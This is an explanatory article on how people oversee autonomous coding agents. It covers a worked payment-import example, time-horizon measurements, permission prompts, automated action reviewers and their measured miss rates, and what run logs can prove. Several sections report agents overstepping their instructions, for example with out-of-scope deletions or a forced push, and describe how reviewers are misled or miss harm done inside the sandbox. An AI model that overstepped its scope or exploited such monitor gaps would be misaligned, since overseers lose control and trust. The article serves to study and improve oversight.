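# Human oversight of autonomous coding agents: what a person can verify when the agent plans, tests and revises by itself

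## What does a coding agent do on its own, and what does it leave for a person to check?

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project in a loop. It proposes an action, such as opening a file or running a command, receives the result, and repeats this until it stops. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. A person types a request in ordinary language, and minutes or hours later the agent delivers a change to the software with a message describing it. Human oversight of coding agents means directing, limiting and checking this work. It is harder than checking a colleague's code because the agent also reads the old code, chooses an approach, tries out the new code and decides that it is finished, which are the steps where a programmer used to notice problems.

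The model only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, carries out the actions, returns the results and enforces permissions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on AI agents, describes this process as a loop with four parts: infer a next step, call a tool, observe the result, and use that result in the next step. At a minimum, the harness sets the model's standing instructions, the actions it can take, the format of the results, how much of the history it sees at once, and the rule for stopping. Many harnesses add cost limits, approval gates, monitoring and a sandbox, which is an enforced boundary on the files, network addresses and commands the agent can reach.

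For this reason, Zhu and Cai treat any result as the product of a configured system, S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H is the harness, E is the environment it acts in, and U is the user or institution that delegates authority to it. The same model can delete a database under one harness and be unable to reach it under another.

### One run, step by step

Suppose a small company receives a file of payments from its bank every night. A program called the payment import adds each payment to the company's database and marks the matching invoice as paid. One night the program crashes halfway through the file. Someone restarts it, and it adds the payments from the first half again. The next morning an employee opens a coding agent in the project's folder and types, "Make the payment import safe to run twice. Don't change the invoicing code." The agent works in a sandbox that holds a copy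 of the project and a test database with invented customers. The only network address it can reach is the server where the company keeps its code.

The agent first plans to find the import code, find a way to recognise payments already in the database, skip them, and add a test. It then reads the import program, the description of the database tables, the existing tests and a sample bank file with 20 payments. The file has a payment reference column, and the agent decides to treat rows with the same reference as the same payment.

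The agent then makes three edits. It changes the import to look up each reference and skip the row if the payment is already there. In another file, it writes a small database change that makes this lookup fast. Finally, it writes a test, a short program that runs part of the software and compares the result with the expected one. This test imports the sample file twice and checks that the database contains 20 payments. The test oracle is whatever decides that an output is right. Here it is the number 20, but it can also be an older version of the program or a person looking at the screen. Because the agent chose this oracle itself, the oracle can repeat the agent's misunderstandings.

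The agent then runs the 41 existing tests, which pass. It applies the database change to the test database and runs the new test, which fails with a count of 23. It prints the extra rows and finds three payments for which the bank left the reference blank. It edits the import again so that, when there is no reference, two rows with the same date, payer and amount count as the same payment. It runs all 42 tests, and they pass.

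The agent's last command sends the change to the code server and opens a pull request, a proposed code change to be reviewed before it enters the project. The pull request contains the diff, which lists the lines added, removed and changed. It also contains a work report, placed above the diff, in which the agent states that importing the same file twice no longer creates duplicates and that all 42 tests pass.

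Both statements are true, but the import has a new fault. Some of the company's customers pay two identical invoices on the same day. If the bank leaves both references blank, the import drops the second payment, even on its first run. The sample file contains no such pair, so no test fails. The company's accountant knows about these customers, but there is no record of them in the project's files.

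### Where a person could have decided something

A human checkpoint is a point where work stops until a person decides whether and how it continues. The most common kind during a run is the permission prompt, a request for a person to approve one action before it runs. Some harnesses pass that decision to an automated action reviewer, a separate model that approves or blocks actions in the person's place. If the company's harness stopped for a decision at every opportunity, the employee would make 16 decisions, counting the original request.

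| Point in the run | What a person could decide | Decisions in this run | Decisions left when the agent works alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and settings | What to ask for, and what the sandbox allows | 1 | 1 |
| Plan | Whether the approach is sound, before any file changes | 1 | 0 |
| Rule for recognising a payment | Whether equal references mean the same payment | 1 | 0 |
| Edits | Whether to accept each change to a file | 4 | 0 |
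| Commands | Whether each command may run | 6 | 0 |
| Failed test | Whether the code, the test or the request needs to change | 1 | 0 |
| Pull request | Whether to merge the change, send it back or discard it | 1 | 1 |
| Release | Whether the new import may handle real payments | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 16 | 3 |

A person who watches the run can also interrupt it at any moment, but the run does not wait for that.

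Some of the 13 decisions that disappear matter more than others. Approving the command that runs the tests would have changed nothing. The decision that mattered came when the test failed. If the agent had stopped then and asked whether the same date, payer and amount always mean the same payment, the accountant could have answered in a sentence. By the pull request, that question is only implicit in a condition in a few lines of code, and the reviewer has to notice it before anyone can answer it.

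Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* that research on coding agents has neglected their users, model a run as a sequence of small actions. The agent groups these actions into segments, each with a control point, such as a choice between two approaches or a request for confirmation. If the agent exposes its control points, the user can redirect the work midway. Otherwise the user can only accept or reject the finished result. Wang and colleagues write that a rejection often leads to a "clarification spiral". The agent starts building before it has worked out the unstated constraints, the user rejects the result and explains more, and the next attempt brings new misunderstandings.

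### How much work runs unattended

The payment import is a small job, perhaps an hour or two for a programmer new to the company, and agents now complete far larger ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, expresses their size as a time horizon. Since May 2026, METR's page of running measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has carried a warning that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks then in use. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and it shows that some capabilities are still improving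 exponentially. In the original plot, the length of the tasks that leading models could complete doubled every four months.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, in hours of human work. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve that gives the agent's chance of success for each length of task. With t for the human time, h for the horizon and β for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the curve has the form

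p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. Requiring a higher success rate gives a shorter horizon. If β is 1, for instance, a model with a 50 percent horizon of eight hours has an 80 percent horizon of two hours.

A ten-hour horizon means that an agent is expected to succeed about 50 percent of the time on tasks that take a human expert ten hours. According to METR, the number does not measure how long an agent can act alone, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Zhu and Cai argue that human completion time stands in for a task's complexity and does not show how long an agent can safely go unattended. The 50 percent rate also does not mean that the agent has an even chance on every task. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an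 agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The growth rate also needs careful interpretation. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes a person. For tasks that take a person between two and 30 minutes, difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose with length. A model therefore moves from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. The usual assumption was fairly accurate outside that range, so the correction mainly affects the earlier, shorter horizons.

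The figure's main limitation for oversight is the kind of task it is based on. The tasks on METR's page are self-contained and well specified, and a program can score the result. The human comparison is someone with little context, such as a new hire or a freelancer. The agent in the payment example did about what a competent new hire might have done, including the mistake about identical invoices. METR also reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when their work is scored as a whole instead of by an automatic check.

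According to Newsroom America, OpenAI found that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the tasks in METR's original suite, which are easier to do and to check. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's figures, agents finished 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help and failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models).

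Even so, the volume of agent work is large. OpenAI's September post *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who use coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once, and agents that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the company's research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, points out that this figure measures running time, not discoveries or successful experiments. Running time is the relevant quantity for oversight, because at that ratio the researchers could not follow every run from start to finish, one at a time, even if they did nothing else.

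### What the run leaves behind

People who didn't watch a run have to judge it from the evidence it leaves. Software work leaves more evidence than most work that agents do. Zhu and Cai remark that a narrow coding agent with tests and a diff may be easier to verify than a stronger general model that operates an account through the screen. The payment run leaves seven kinds of evidence.

- The plan can answer how the agent understood the request and which approach it meant to take.
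- The requested actions can answer what the agent tried to do, including anything the harness blocked.
- The trace, the time-ordered record of the run's messages, actions and results, can answer what happened and in what order, for example whether the tests ran after the last edit.
- The work report can answer what the agent claims to have done and established.
- The tests can answer whether the software gives the expected output in the cases they cover.
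- The diff can answer exactly which lines changed, and so whether the agent touched the invoicing code.
- The running program can answer what the import does with a real bank file.

People put three different questions to this evidence, and a good answer to one does not settle the others.

A person has to check whether the agent stayed within its bounds, because the sandbox enforces only some of them, such as the limit on network addresses. Others are only instructions. The employee asked the agent to leave the invoicing code alone, but that code was in the same folder and nothing prevented an edit. An agent could produce a perfect import and still exceed its bounds along the way, and the finished code might not show it.

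To check whether the agent did what it says it did, a person compares its work report with the run. If the agent had reported 42 passing tests without running them after its last edit, the report would have been false even if the code was right.

Whether the result is what the user wanted depends on the specification, the statement of what the software is supposed to do, which here was a single sentence. Wang and colleagues distinguish the specification the user has in mind from the one the agent infers from the request. The employee meant that each real payment should count once, but the agent inferred that no two matching rows should both count. In the invented run, the agent stayed within its limits and reported truthfully, but the company would still have lost track of some of its customers' money.

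Wang and colleagues also propose a measure of how well people can judge such results. They define verifiability as the expected agreement between a person's verdict on the agent's output and the correct verdict. If a reviewer judges 100 pull requests and is right about 70, verifiability, measured as simple accuracy, is 0.7. Accuracy alone can mislead, because a reviewer who approves everything unread will score 0.9 when nine in ten changes are sound, while stopping none of the faulty ones. An evaluation therefore also needs to report the share of faulty changes that the reviewer stops.

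## How often do people still approve an agent's actions, and do they catch the dangerous ones?

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a reviewer when most proposed actions are harmless, so studies of permission prompts report two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that get through. The false-block rate is the share of safe actions that a person or a program stops, and it is needed because a reviewer could avoid every miss by blocking everything. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures for both kinds of error while moving approval decisions from the user to a second model.

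### From a prompt for every action to automated reviewers

Claude Code at first asked for approval before nearly any action that could change something. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents the technical and safety features of AI agents on the market, lists it as read-only by default and requiring explicit approval to edit files and run commands. Codex relies more on its sandbox. OpenAI's documentation describes three common approval policies. Under `untrusted`, Codex asks before running any command outside a trusted set. Under `on-request`, it works freely inside the sandbox and asks when it needs to go outside it. Under `never`, it does not ask.

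Anthropic acknowledges in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the announcement of its automated reviewer, that frequent approval prompts kept users from starting a large task and walking away. Many users responded by writing allow rules, which approve in advance every command that begins in a certain way. A rule for one code-formatting command carries little risk, but a rule for every command that begins with `python` lets the agent do nearly anything without approval, because a Python program can delete files or send them over the network. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had a rule of this kind.

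Other users turned the prompts off. Claude Code's `bypassPermissions` mode does this, and so does Codex's Full Access, which also removes the sandbox. Anthropic recommends using `bypassPermissions` only in isolated environments, where the agent cannot damage the rest of the machine.

Many users let the agent run commands without asking them first. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026, and that the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent had rules for interpreters such as Python that have much the same effect. About 62 percent had used the bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started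 in bypass mode. Without an automated reviewer, then, most actions would probably have gone unreviewed for many users.

Anthropic was the first to offer such a reviewer, called auto mode, and OpenAI followed with Auto-review in late April 2026. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists auto mode as the default on every plan from version 2.1.283. Codex sends prompts to the user unless Auto-review is turned on.

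### How auto mode and Auto-review decide

In auto mode, the harness puts each action through a fixed series of steps, and the first one that applies settles the matter. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* gives the order:

1. The harness looks for a rule the user has written. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule brings up a prompt, and an allow rule lets the action run. Auto mode sets aside allow rules that are broad enough to run any code, such as a rule for all Python commands.
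2. If no rule applies, the harness lets the agent read files and edit files in the project folder without review. A few protected locations, such as Claude Code's own settings, are exceptions.
3. Everything else goes to the automated reviewer, which Anthropic calls the classifier. This covers most shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

The reviewer works in two stages, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In the first, a model gives only a yes-or-no answer on whether to block the action, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, the model receives the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions, and the two together blocked 0.4 percent. But on 52 real cases in which the agent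 had overstepped its instructions, adding the second stage raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6 percent to 17 percent.

The reviewer's input contains the user's messages, the agent's tool calls apart from simple lookups, and the project's standing instructions. The harness leaves out the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot argue the reviewer into approving something. It also leaves out the results of earlier actions, because a file or web page may contain instructions planted to mislead the model. As a result, if the agent looks up a list of running jobs and then cancels one by its number, the reviewer cannot tell whether the number came from the list or the agent made it up. Anthropic accepted this limitation after testing the alternatives. The reviewer did worse on cases of overstepping when it also saw the explanations and results, and it blocked things that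 users had plainly asked for when it saw only the tool calls.

After a block, the agent receives a refusal and looks for another way to do the task. In most sessions the refusal is a fixed phrase that gives no reason. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the permission prompts return. In a run with nobody to ask, the blocked action does not happen and the agent keeps working.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* instead describes a system that reviews only actions the sandbox would block. When the agent needs to cross that boundary, for example to reach a blocked network address or write to a folder outside its limits, it files a request. A separate Codex agent approves or denies the request and gives a reason. This reviewer receives more information than its counterpart in Claude Code. It gets the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their outputs,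 but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does.

When Codex denies an action, it instructs the agent not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. The agent must find a materially safer way or stop and ask the user. Three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews, end the agent's current turn. The user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can still refuse it.

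The payment import from the previous section shows how little of a run may be reviewed. The agent made four edits and ran six commands. In auto mode, the edits would skip the reviewer, and the commands would go to it unless a rule already covered them. In Codex with Auto-review, none of the ten actions would need review, because the only outside address the agent used was the code server, which the sandbox already allowed. None of the ten actions was dangerous, and neither system would have caught the fault that drops some customers' payments.

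Auto mode would not have stopped an edit to the invoicing code either, although the employee had ruled it out. Its reviewer treats a limit stated in conversation as a reason to block an action, but does not check file edits in the project folder. Anthropic says a stated limit can also get lost when the harness condenses a long conversation, and recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

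### How few actions reach a person

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect of Auto-review with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The agents carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox, without review. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have stopped the run for a permission prompt. Auto-review approved 713 of these and denied seven. After four denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

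A person therefore decided on about three of every 10,000 actions, whereas manual approval would have required 720 decisions. That is a 240-fold reduction in this sample, and OpenAI says the reduction is usually about 200-fold. The company calls the sample illustrative and notes that the ratios depend on the sandbox settings and the kind of work.

The snapshot does not show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. OpenAI also found that Auto-review approved 99.1 percent of the requests that OpenAI staff had approved in March 2026. This is good evidence that the reviewer rarely blocks requests people would approve, but it is evidence of safety only to the extent that those employees checked the requests carefully. Trębacz and colleagues themselves list fatigue and lack of expertise among the reasons people approve commands they do not understand.

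OpenAI tested the safety of Auto-review on constructed cases. Auto-review denied 90.3 percent of the cases where an agent overstepped by transferring data, weakening security or doing something irreversible. It also denied 99.3 percent of a set of prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material the agent reads. When OpenAI added destructive deletions and data tampering to the prompt injection set, the denial rate fell to 90.2 percent. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses were not serious enough to deny, and that the company's researchers often agreed.

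Anthropic has published no such breakdown for auto mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. At Gusto, a business software company that uses auto mode widely, about ten percent of sessions since mid-May contained at least one denial.

### How people respond to the prompts they get

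When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it reported that users accepted 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, and by August 2026 its figure was 97 percent. The company takes this as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex, a habit known as approval fatigue.

The rate alone does not prove that, since an attentive user would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. The employee in the payment example would have been right to approve all six commands. Anthropic's comparison with plans is more informative. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, but only three percent of single actions. People evidently do object when asked about the direction of the work. They may do so for reasons unrelated to danger, such as wanting a simpler approach, so the gap does not directly measure attention.

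How people oversee the agent also changes with experience. In February 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of Claude Code sessions, reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 or more sessions did so in over 40 percent. The interruption rate also rose, from five percent for people with around ten sessions to about nine percent for experienced users.

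Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to stepping in when something looks wrong. It cautions that Claude Code asked about every action by default at the time, so part of the rise may only reflect users adjusting the settings to suit them. People who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who quit after ten.

Developers cite mistakes in an agent's work more often than danger as a reason to interrupt it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked why they step in. The most common answers were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65 percent), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 percent) or had changed more than they asked for (51 percent). Only 34 percent mentioned a risky or destructive command.

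Developers in the survey also reported how often they approve seven types of action without close review. Of the 203, 64 percent (130) often did so for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21 percent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 percent for accessing the internet and outside services.

Developers who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving actions. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 64 (61 percent) often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Among the other developers, 65 of 97 (67 percent) did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action without a close look, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Wu, Wermke and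 colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, whereas at an approval prompt they have to predict the effect of an action that has not happened yet.

Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Of the 147 who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of the 46 who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they did because heavy users might both hear more about incidents and approve more. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to review the remaining approvals less closely, and the researchers found no sign that they compensated with other safeguards.

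These results are self-reported by volunteers and paid survey participants. The researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after screening out duplicates, suspiciously fast answers and apparent bots. The 61 percent is a share of developers and doesn't measure what share of actions they approve unread. Approving a familiar, low-risk action quickly can also be sensible. To find out whether people stop dangerous actions, a study would have to present them with some.

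### The study of 1,053 testers

In a study it published in August 2026, Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew that this was a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was of interest. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. Anthropic then tested auto mode on the same commands.

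The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode blocked it in 937, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands the testers approved, and that the testers rejected six that auto mode allowed.

These four counts are enough to complete the table. Auto mode blocked 937 commands, 800 of which the human reviewers missed, so both caught the other 137. The reviewers caught 143, six of which auto mode missed, which also gives 137. Subtracting the 137, the 800 and the six from the total of 1,053 leaves 110 commands that neither caught.

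| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about five percent (see the column for commands that auto mode allowed). If their catches had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught 13.6 percent, or about 16. The commands that auto mode missed were apparently also harder for people to recognise. Adding the testers as a second check, so that a command was stopped if either they or auto mode objected, would have raised the catch rate from auto mode's 89.0 percent to 89.6 percent.

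The testers also got worse at catching dangerous commands as sessions went on. They rejected about 17 percent of them early in a session and about five percent after 50 or more earlier prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue could explain this decline, but not why the testers rejected so few dangerous commands early on, when they had seen few prompts.

### How far the result carries over to real projects

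Anthropic concludes that auto mode is safer than a typical user's handling of permission prompts. The study supports this well for commands whose danger is plain from the text. Even if people were three times as vigilant when working on their own projects, they would stop only about 41 percent of these commands, less than half of auto mode's rate. The size of the gap in real use is much less certain.

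The testers had nothing of their own at stake. A developer whose company depends on a database has more reason to read a command that touches it, and knows which databases matter. But that developer may also have answered thousands of prompts over several months, almost all of them harmless, and no test session can reproduce that experience. The study also compares auto mode with average behaviour. Anthropic wrote in its earlier account of auto mode that switching is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

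Each tester faced a single planted command, so the study did not measure how well people do after they have caught one and become suspicious. Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, auto mode's 89 percent depends heavily on which ones the researchers picked. The published results also omit how many harmless commands the testers rejected and how many auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions. Anthropic's earlier false-block rate of 0.4 percent suggests that auto mode did not reach 89 percent by blocking indiscriminately, but that rate comes from a different set of actions.

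Anthropic also paid for the study of its own product and published it in the post that announced the new default. In the same post, it reported that business customers using auto mode deliver about 25 percent more pull requests. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but notes that 11 percent of the dangerous commands would still have gone through and asks for more independent confirmation of the company's security claims.

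To support the study, Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. All came from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

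This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode instead of being assigned one at random. Anthropic advises users to review actions themselves when changing important production systems, and some do. A cloud engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode and verifies each call by hand when he works on production infrastructure. If the most dangerous work ends up in manual sessions, those sessions will contain more serious harm even if manual review is just as good as auto mode. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flag harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, the auto mode percentage falls without any gain in safety.

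### What the automated reviewers miss

Neither company presents its reviewer as a guarantee. Anthropic's documentation warns users not to replace review of sensitive operations with auto mode. Trębacz and colleagues write that testers had misled Auto-review into approving commands, and that they do not expect this class of system to become deterministic. They add that it does not protect against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make requests that look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not review actions.

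Anthropic's figure of 17 percent for real cases of overstepping represents about nine of 52 actions, so few that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. The company collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it later, so cases that nobody noticed are missing. In most of the misses it examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but then accepted something the user had said as permission. For example, a user had asked the agent to clean up a pull request, and the reviewer took this as permission for a forced push, which overwrites the code's shared history.

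Apollo Research, a British company that studies AI safety, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer in response, its miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models running in auto mode, and 5.83 percent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

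In the same test, attacks on the Claude models without a reviewer succeeded 0.09 percent of the time on average, so auto mode had almost none left to stop. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Full Access, which also has no reviewer, succeeded 19.03 percent of the time. Auto-review and the sandbox that comes with it cut that rate by about two thirds. OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review.

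The highest miss rates come from ordinary requests with no attacker involved. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 routine jobs: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and removing stored files. They left many requests vague about which items the agent could touch. A typical request was to clean up "my stale job for ticket 4812" when other people had similar jobs nearby. In 142 cases the agent tried to change something outside the permitted set, and auto mode let 115 of those actions through, a miss rate of 81 percent.

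Part of this came from the order of the steps in auto mode, which allows edits to files in the project folder without sending them to the reviewer. These edits made up 37 percent of all the actions that changed something. Anthropic says it exempts them because people can inspect them later in the project's version history. But in these tests some of the files held live records of jobs and stored items, so editing them had an immediate effect. The reviewer also missed 70.3 percent of the dangerous actions it did examine and blocked 31.9 percent of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues stress that these rates are not comparable with Anthropic's 17 percent, because they designed the tasks to put permitted and forbidden items side by side.

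Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, repeated the 128 tasks in November with newer versions of three products. Auto mode missed 54 percent of the out-of-scope actions, the equivalent mode in Alibaba's Qwen Code missed 80 percent, and Auto-review missed 93 percent. These figures do not rank the reviewers, because each one judged its own agent's actions. The figures are also not very stable. When the researchers gave auto mode the same 24 Claude Code actions three times, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

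They then looked for the cause. Of 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. Under the benchmark's answer key, for instance, the agent could delete only files belonging to the current user, but nobody had told the agent or the reviewer. Using stronger models as reviewers did not solve this. When the researchers added a sentence to each request stating the permitted scope and had the reviewers judge the same actions again, both kinds of error fell.

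| Product | Dangerous actions missed, original request | Dangerous actions missed, scope stated | Safe actions blocked, original request | Safe actions blocked, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Yang and colleagues also had the three agents redo all 128 tasks with the scope stated, and none attempted an out-of-scope action. But the sentences stating the scope came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. A real user would have to think of the right limit in advance, and the researchers did not test partial or mistaken limits.

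This result also qualifies the comparison between people and automated reviewers. In the study of 1,053 testers, the danger was visible in the command, and the model recognised it far more often than people did. In the 128 tasks, whether an action was wrong usually depended on a fact about the user's wishes that no one had written down. A user who reads the prompt may know that fact, as the accountant in the payment example knew about the identical invoices. Neither Ji and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues showed these actions to people, so how often a user would notice is unknown, and the other evidence on attention is not encouraging.

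Some dangers are invisible to both, because the text of a command does not fully determine what it does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that deletes old build files and recompiles the program. In one project it deletes only files that the next build will recreate, but in another, with different build instructions, it deletes the source code and its history, even though a person would see the same words in the prompt.

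They therefore built a system called Caper that first runs each command in a sandbox it can restore. A reviewing model then receives a short report of what the command did, such as the files it changed and the network addresses it tried to reach, and decides whether to keep the result or undo it. On 102 tasks in which a project's own tools concealed the harm, the agent caused harm in 7.8 percent with Caper, against 35.3 to 94.1 percent with the six existing systems they tested, including auto mode. Caper blocked one percent of matching tasks with harmless tools. Wu, Chen and colleagues built both the system and this set of tasks, but Caper also had the lowest rate of harm on a larger benchmark from other researchers, at 6.7 percent against at least 14.8 percent for the others. Caper cannot undo anything that has left the sandbox, such as a message to another server, so it keeps the network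 off while a command runs.

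## Can the record of a run show what the agent did?

People see so few of an agent's actions before they run that they usually have to reconstruct what happened from the trace. Suppose the new payment import has been live for a month when the accountant finds a payment missing. The company wants to know who changed the import, who asked for the change, and whether anyone tested the version that went live. An auditor answers these questions from the surviving evidence.

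Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, argue that an audit has to settle what happened, in what context, whether it complied with a stated policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence can be trusted. For a coding agent, this means that the record has to identify:

- the person, agent or subagent that acted
- the request or approval behind the action
- the exact version of the code that the agent read, changed or tested
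- the result, including failures and refusals
- any sign that entries are missing or that someone has altered them

If a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, nobody can decide from the record whether the agent followed the rule. Nian and colleagues prove this for rules that a program can check. Suppose the company requires that all tests pass on the version that goes live. Even a record with thousands of commands, times and results can't show whether the agent complied unless something connects the test run to a version of the code. Without that connection, the correct verdict is "undecidable" rather than a violation, because the agent may have complied without leaving evidence of it.

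### What each layer records

Several programs write parts of the record. In the table, a commit is a saved version of the project, and an exit code is the number a program returns to signal success or failure.

| Layer | Usual writer | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Harness | The request, the plan, the agent's messages and the work report | Whether the events the agent describes took place |
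| Tool calls and outputs | Harness | The actions the agent requested and the results it received | Effects that the output does not mention, and any calls the harness fails to log |
| System events | Sandbox or operating system | Programs started, files changed, network connections and exit codes | The purpose of an action, and often the content of the output |
| Version control | Version-control program, often run by the agent | The lines in each commit, with a name and a time | Edits undone before the commit, and changes outside the project, such as in a database |
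| Automated builds | Build server | The result of building and testing one exact commit on a separate machine | Everything before the commit, and faults the tests do not cover |

Tool calls are the most detailed layer of the record, but a logged request does not prove that the action took place. Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, examined 3,548 requests to edit files and found that 40, or 1.1 percent, never succeeded. A monitoring program that records an edit when the agent requests it would show all 40 as changes to the code.

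Some harnesses also leave calls out of the record. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends more than one, SWE-agent rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found missing replies of this kind in 19 of 28 SWE-agent runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, though each record looked complete. An action's absence from a log is therefore weak evidence that it did not happen. A study of 20,574 coding-agent sessions discarded many apparent failures because the logs might not have shown every action.

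System events can fill part of this gap. In the earlier example, a clean-up command deletes source code in one project and only temporary files in another, but the tool-call entry is the same in both. A log of file changes shows which files were deleted, but an auditor still needs the conversation to tell whether the user wanted them deleted.

### Subagents, shortened context and hidden reasoning

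On large jobs, the main agent often starts subagents to do parts of the work. Nian and colleagues describe a log that contains a subagent's request to an outside service but not the main agent's instruction that led to it. An auditor can see which agent made the request, but not why. Claude Code's tracing, which is still in beta, avoids this problem within one run. According to Anthropic, a subagent's model requests and tool calls appear under the call that started the subagent, so the whole chain of delegation forms one trace.

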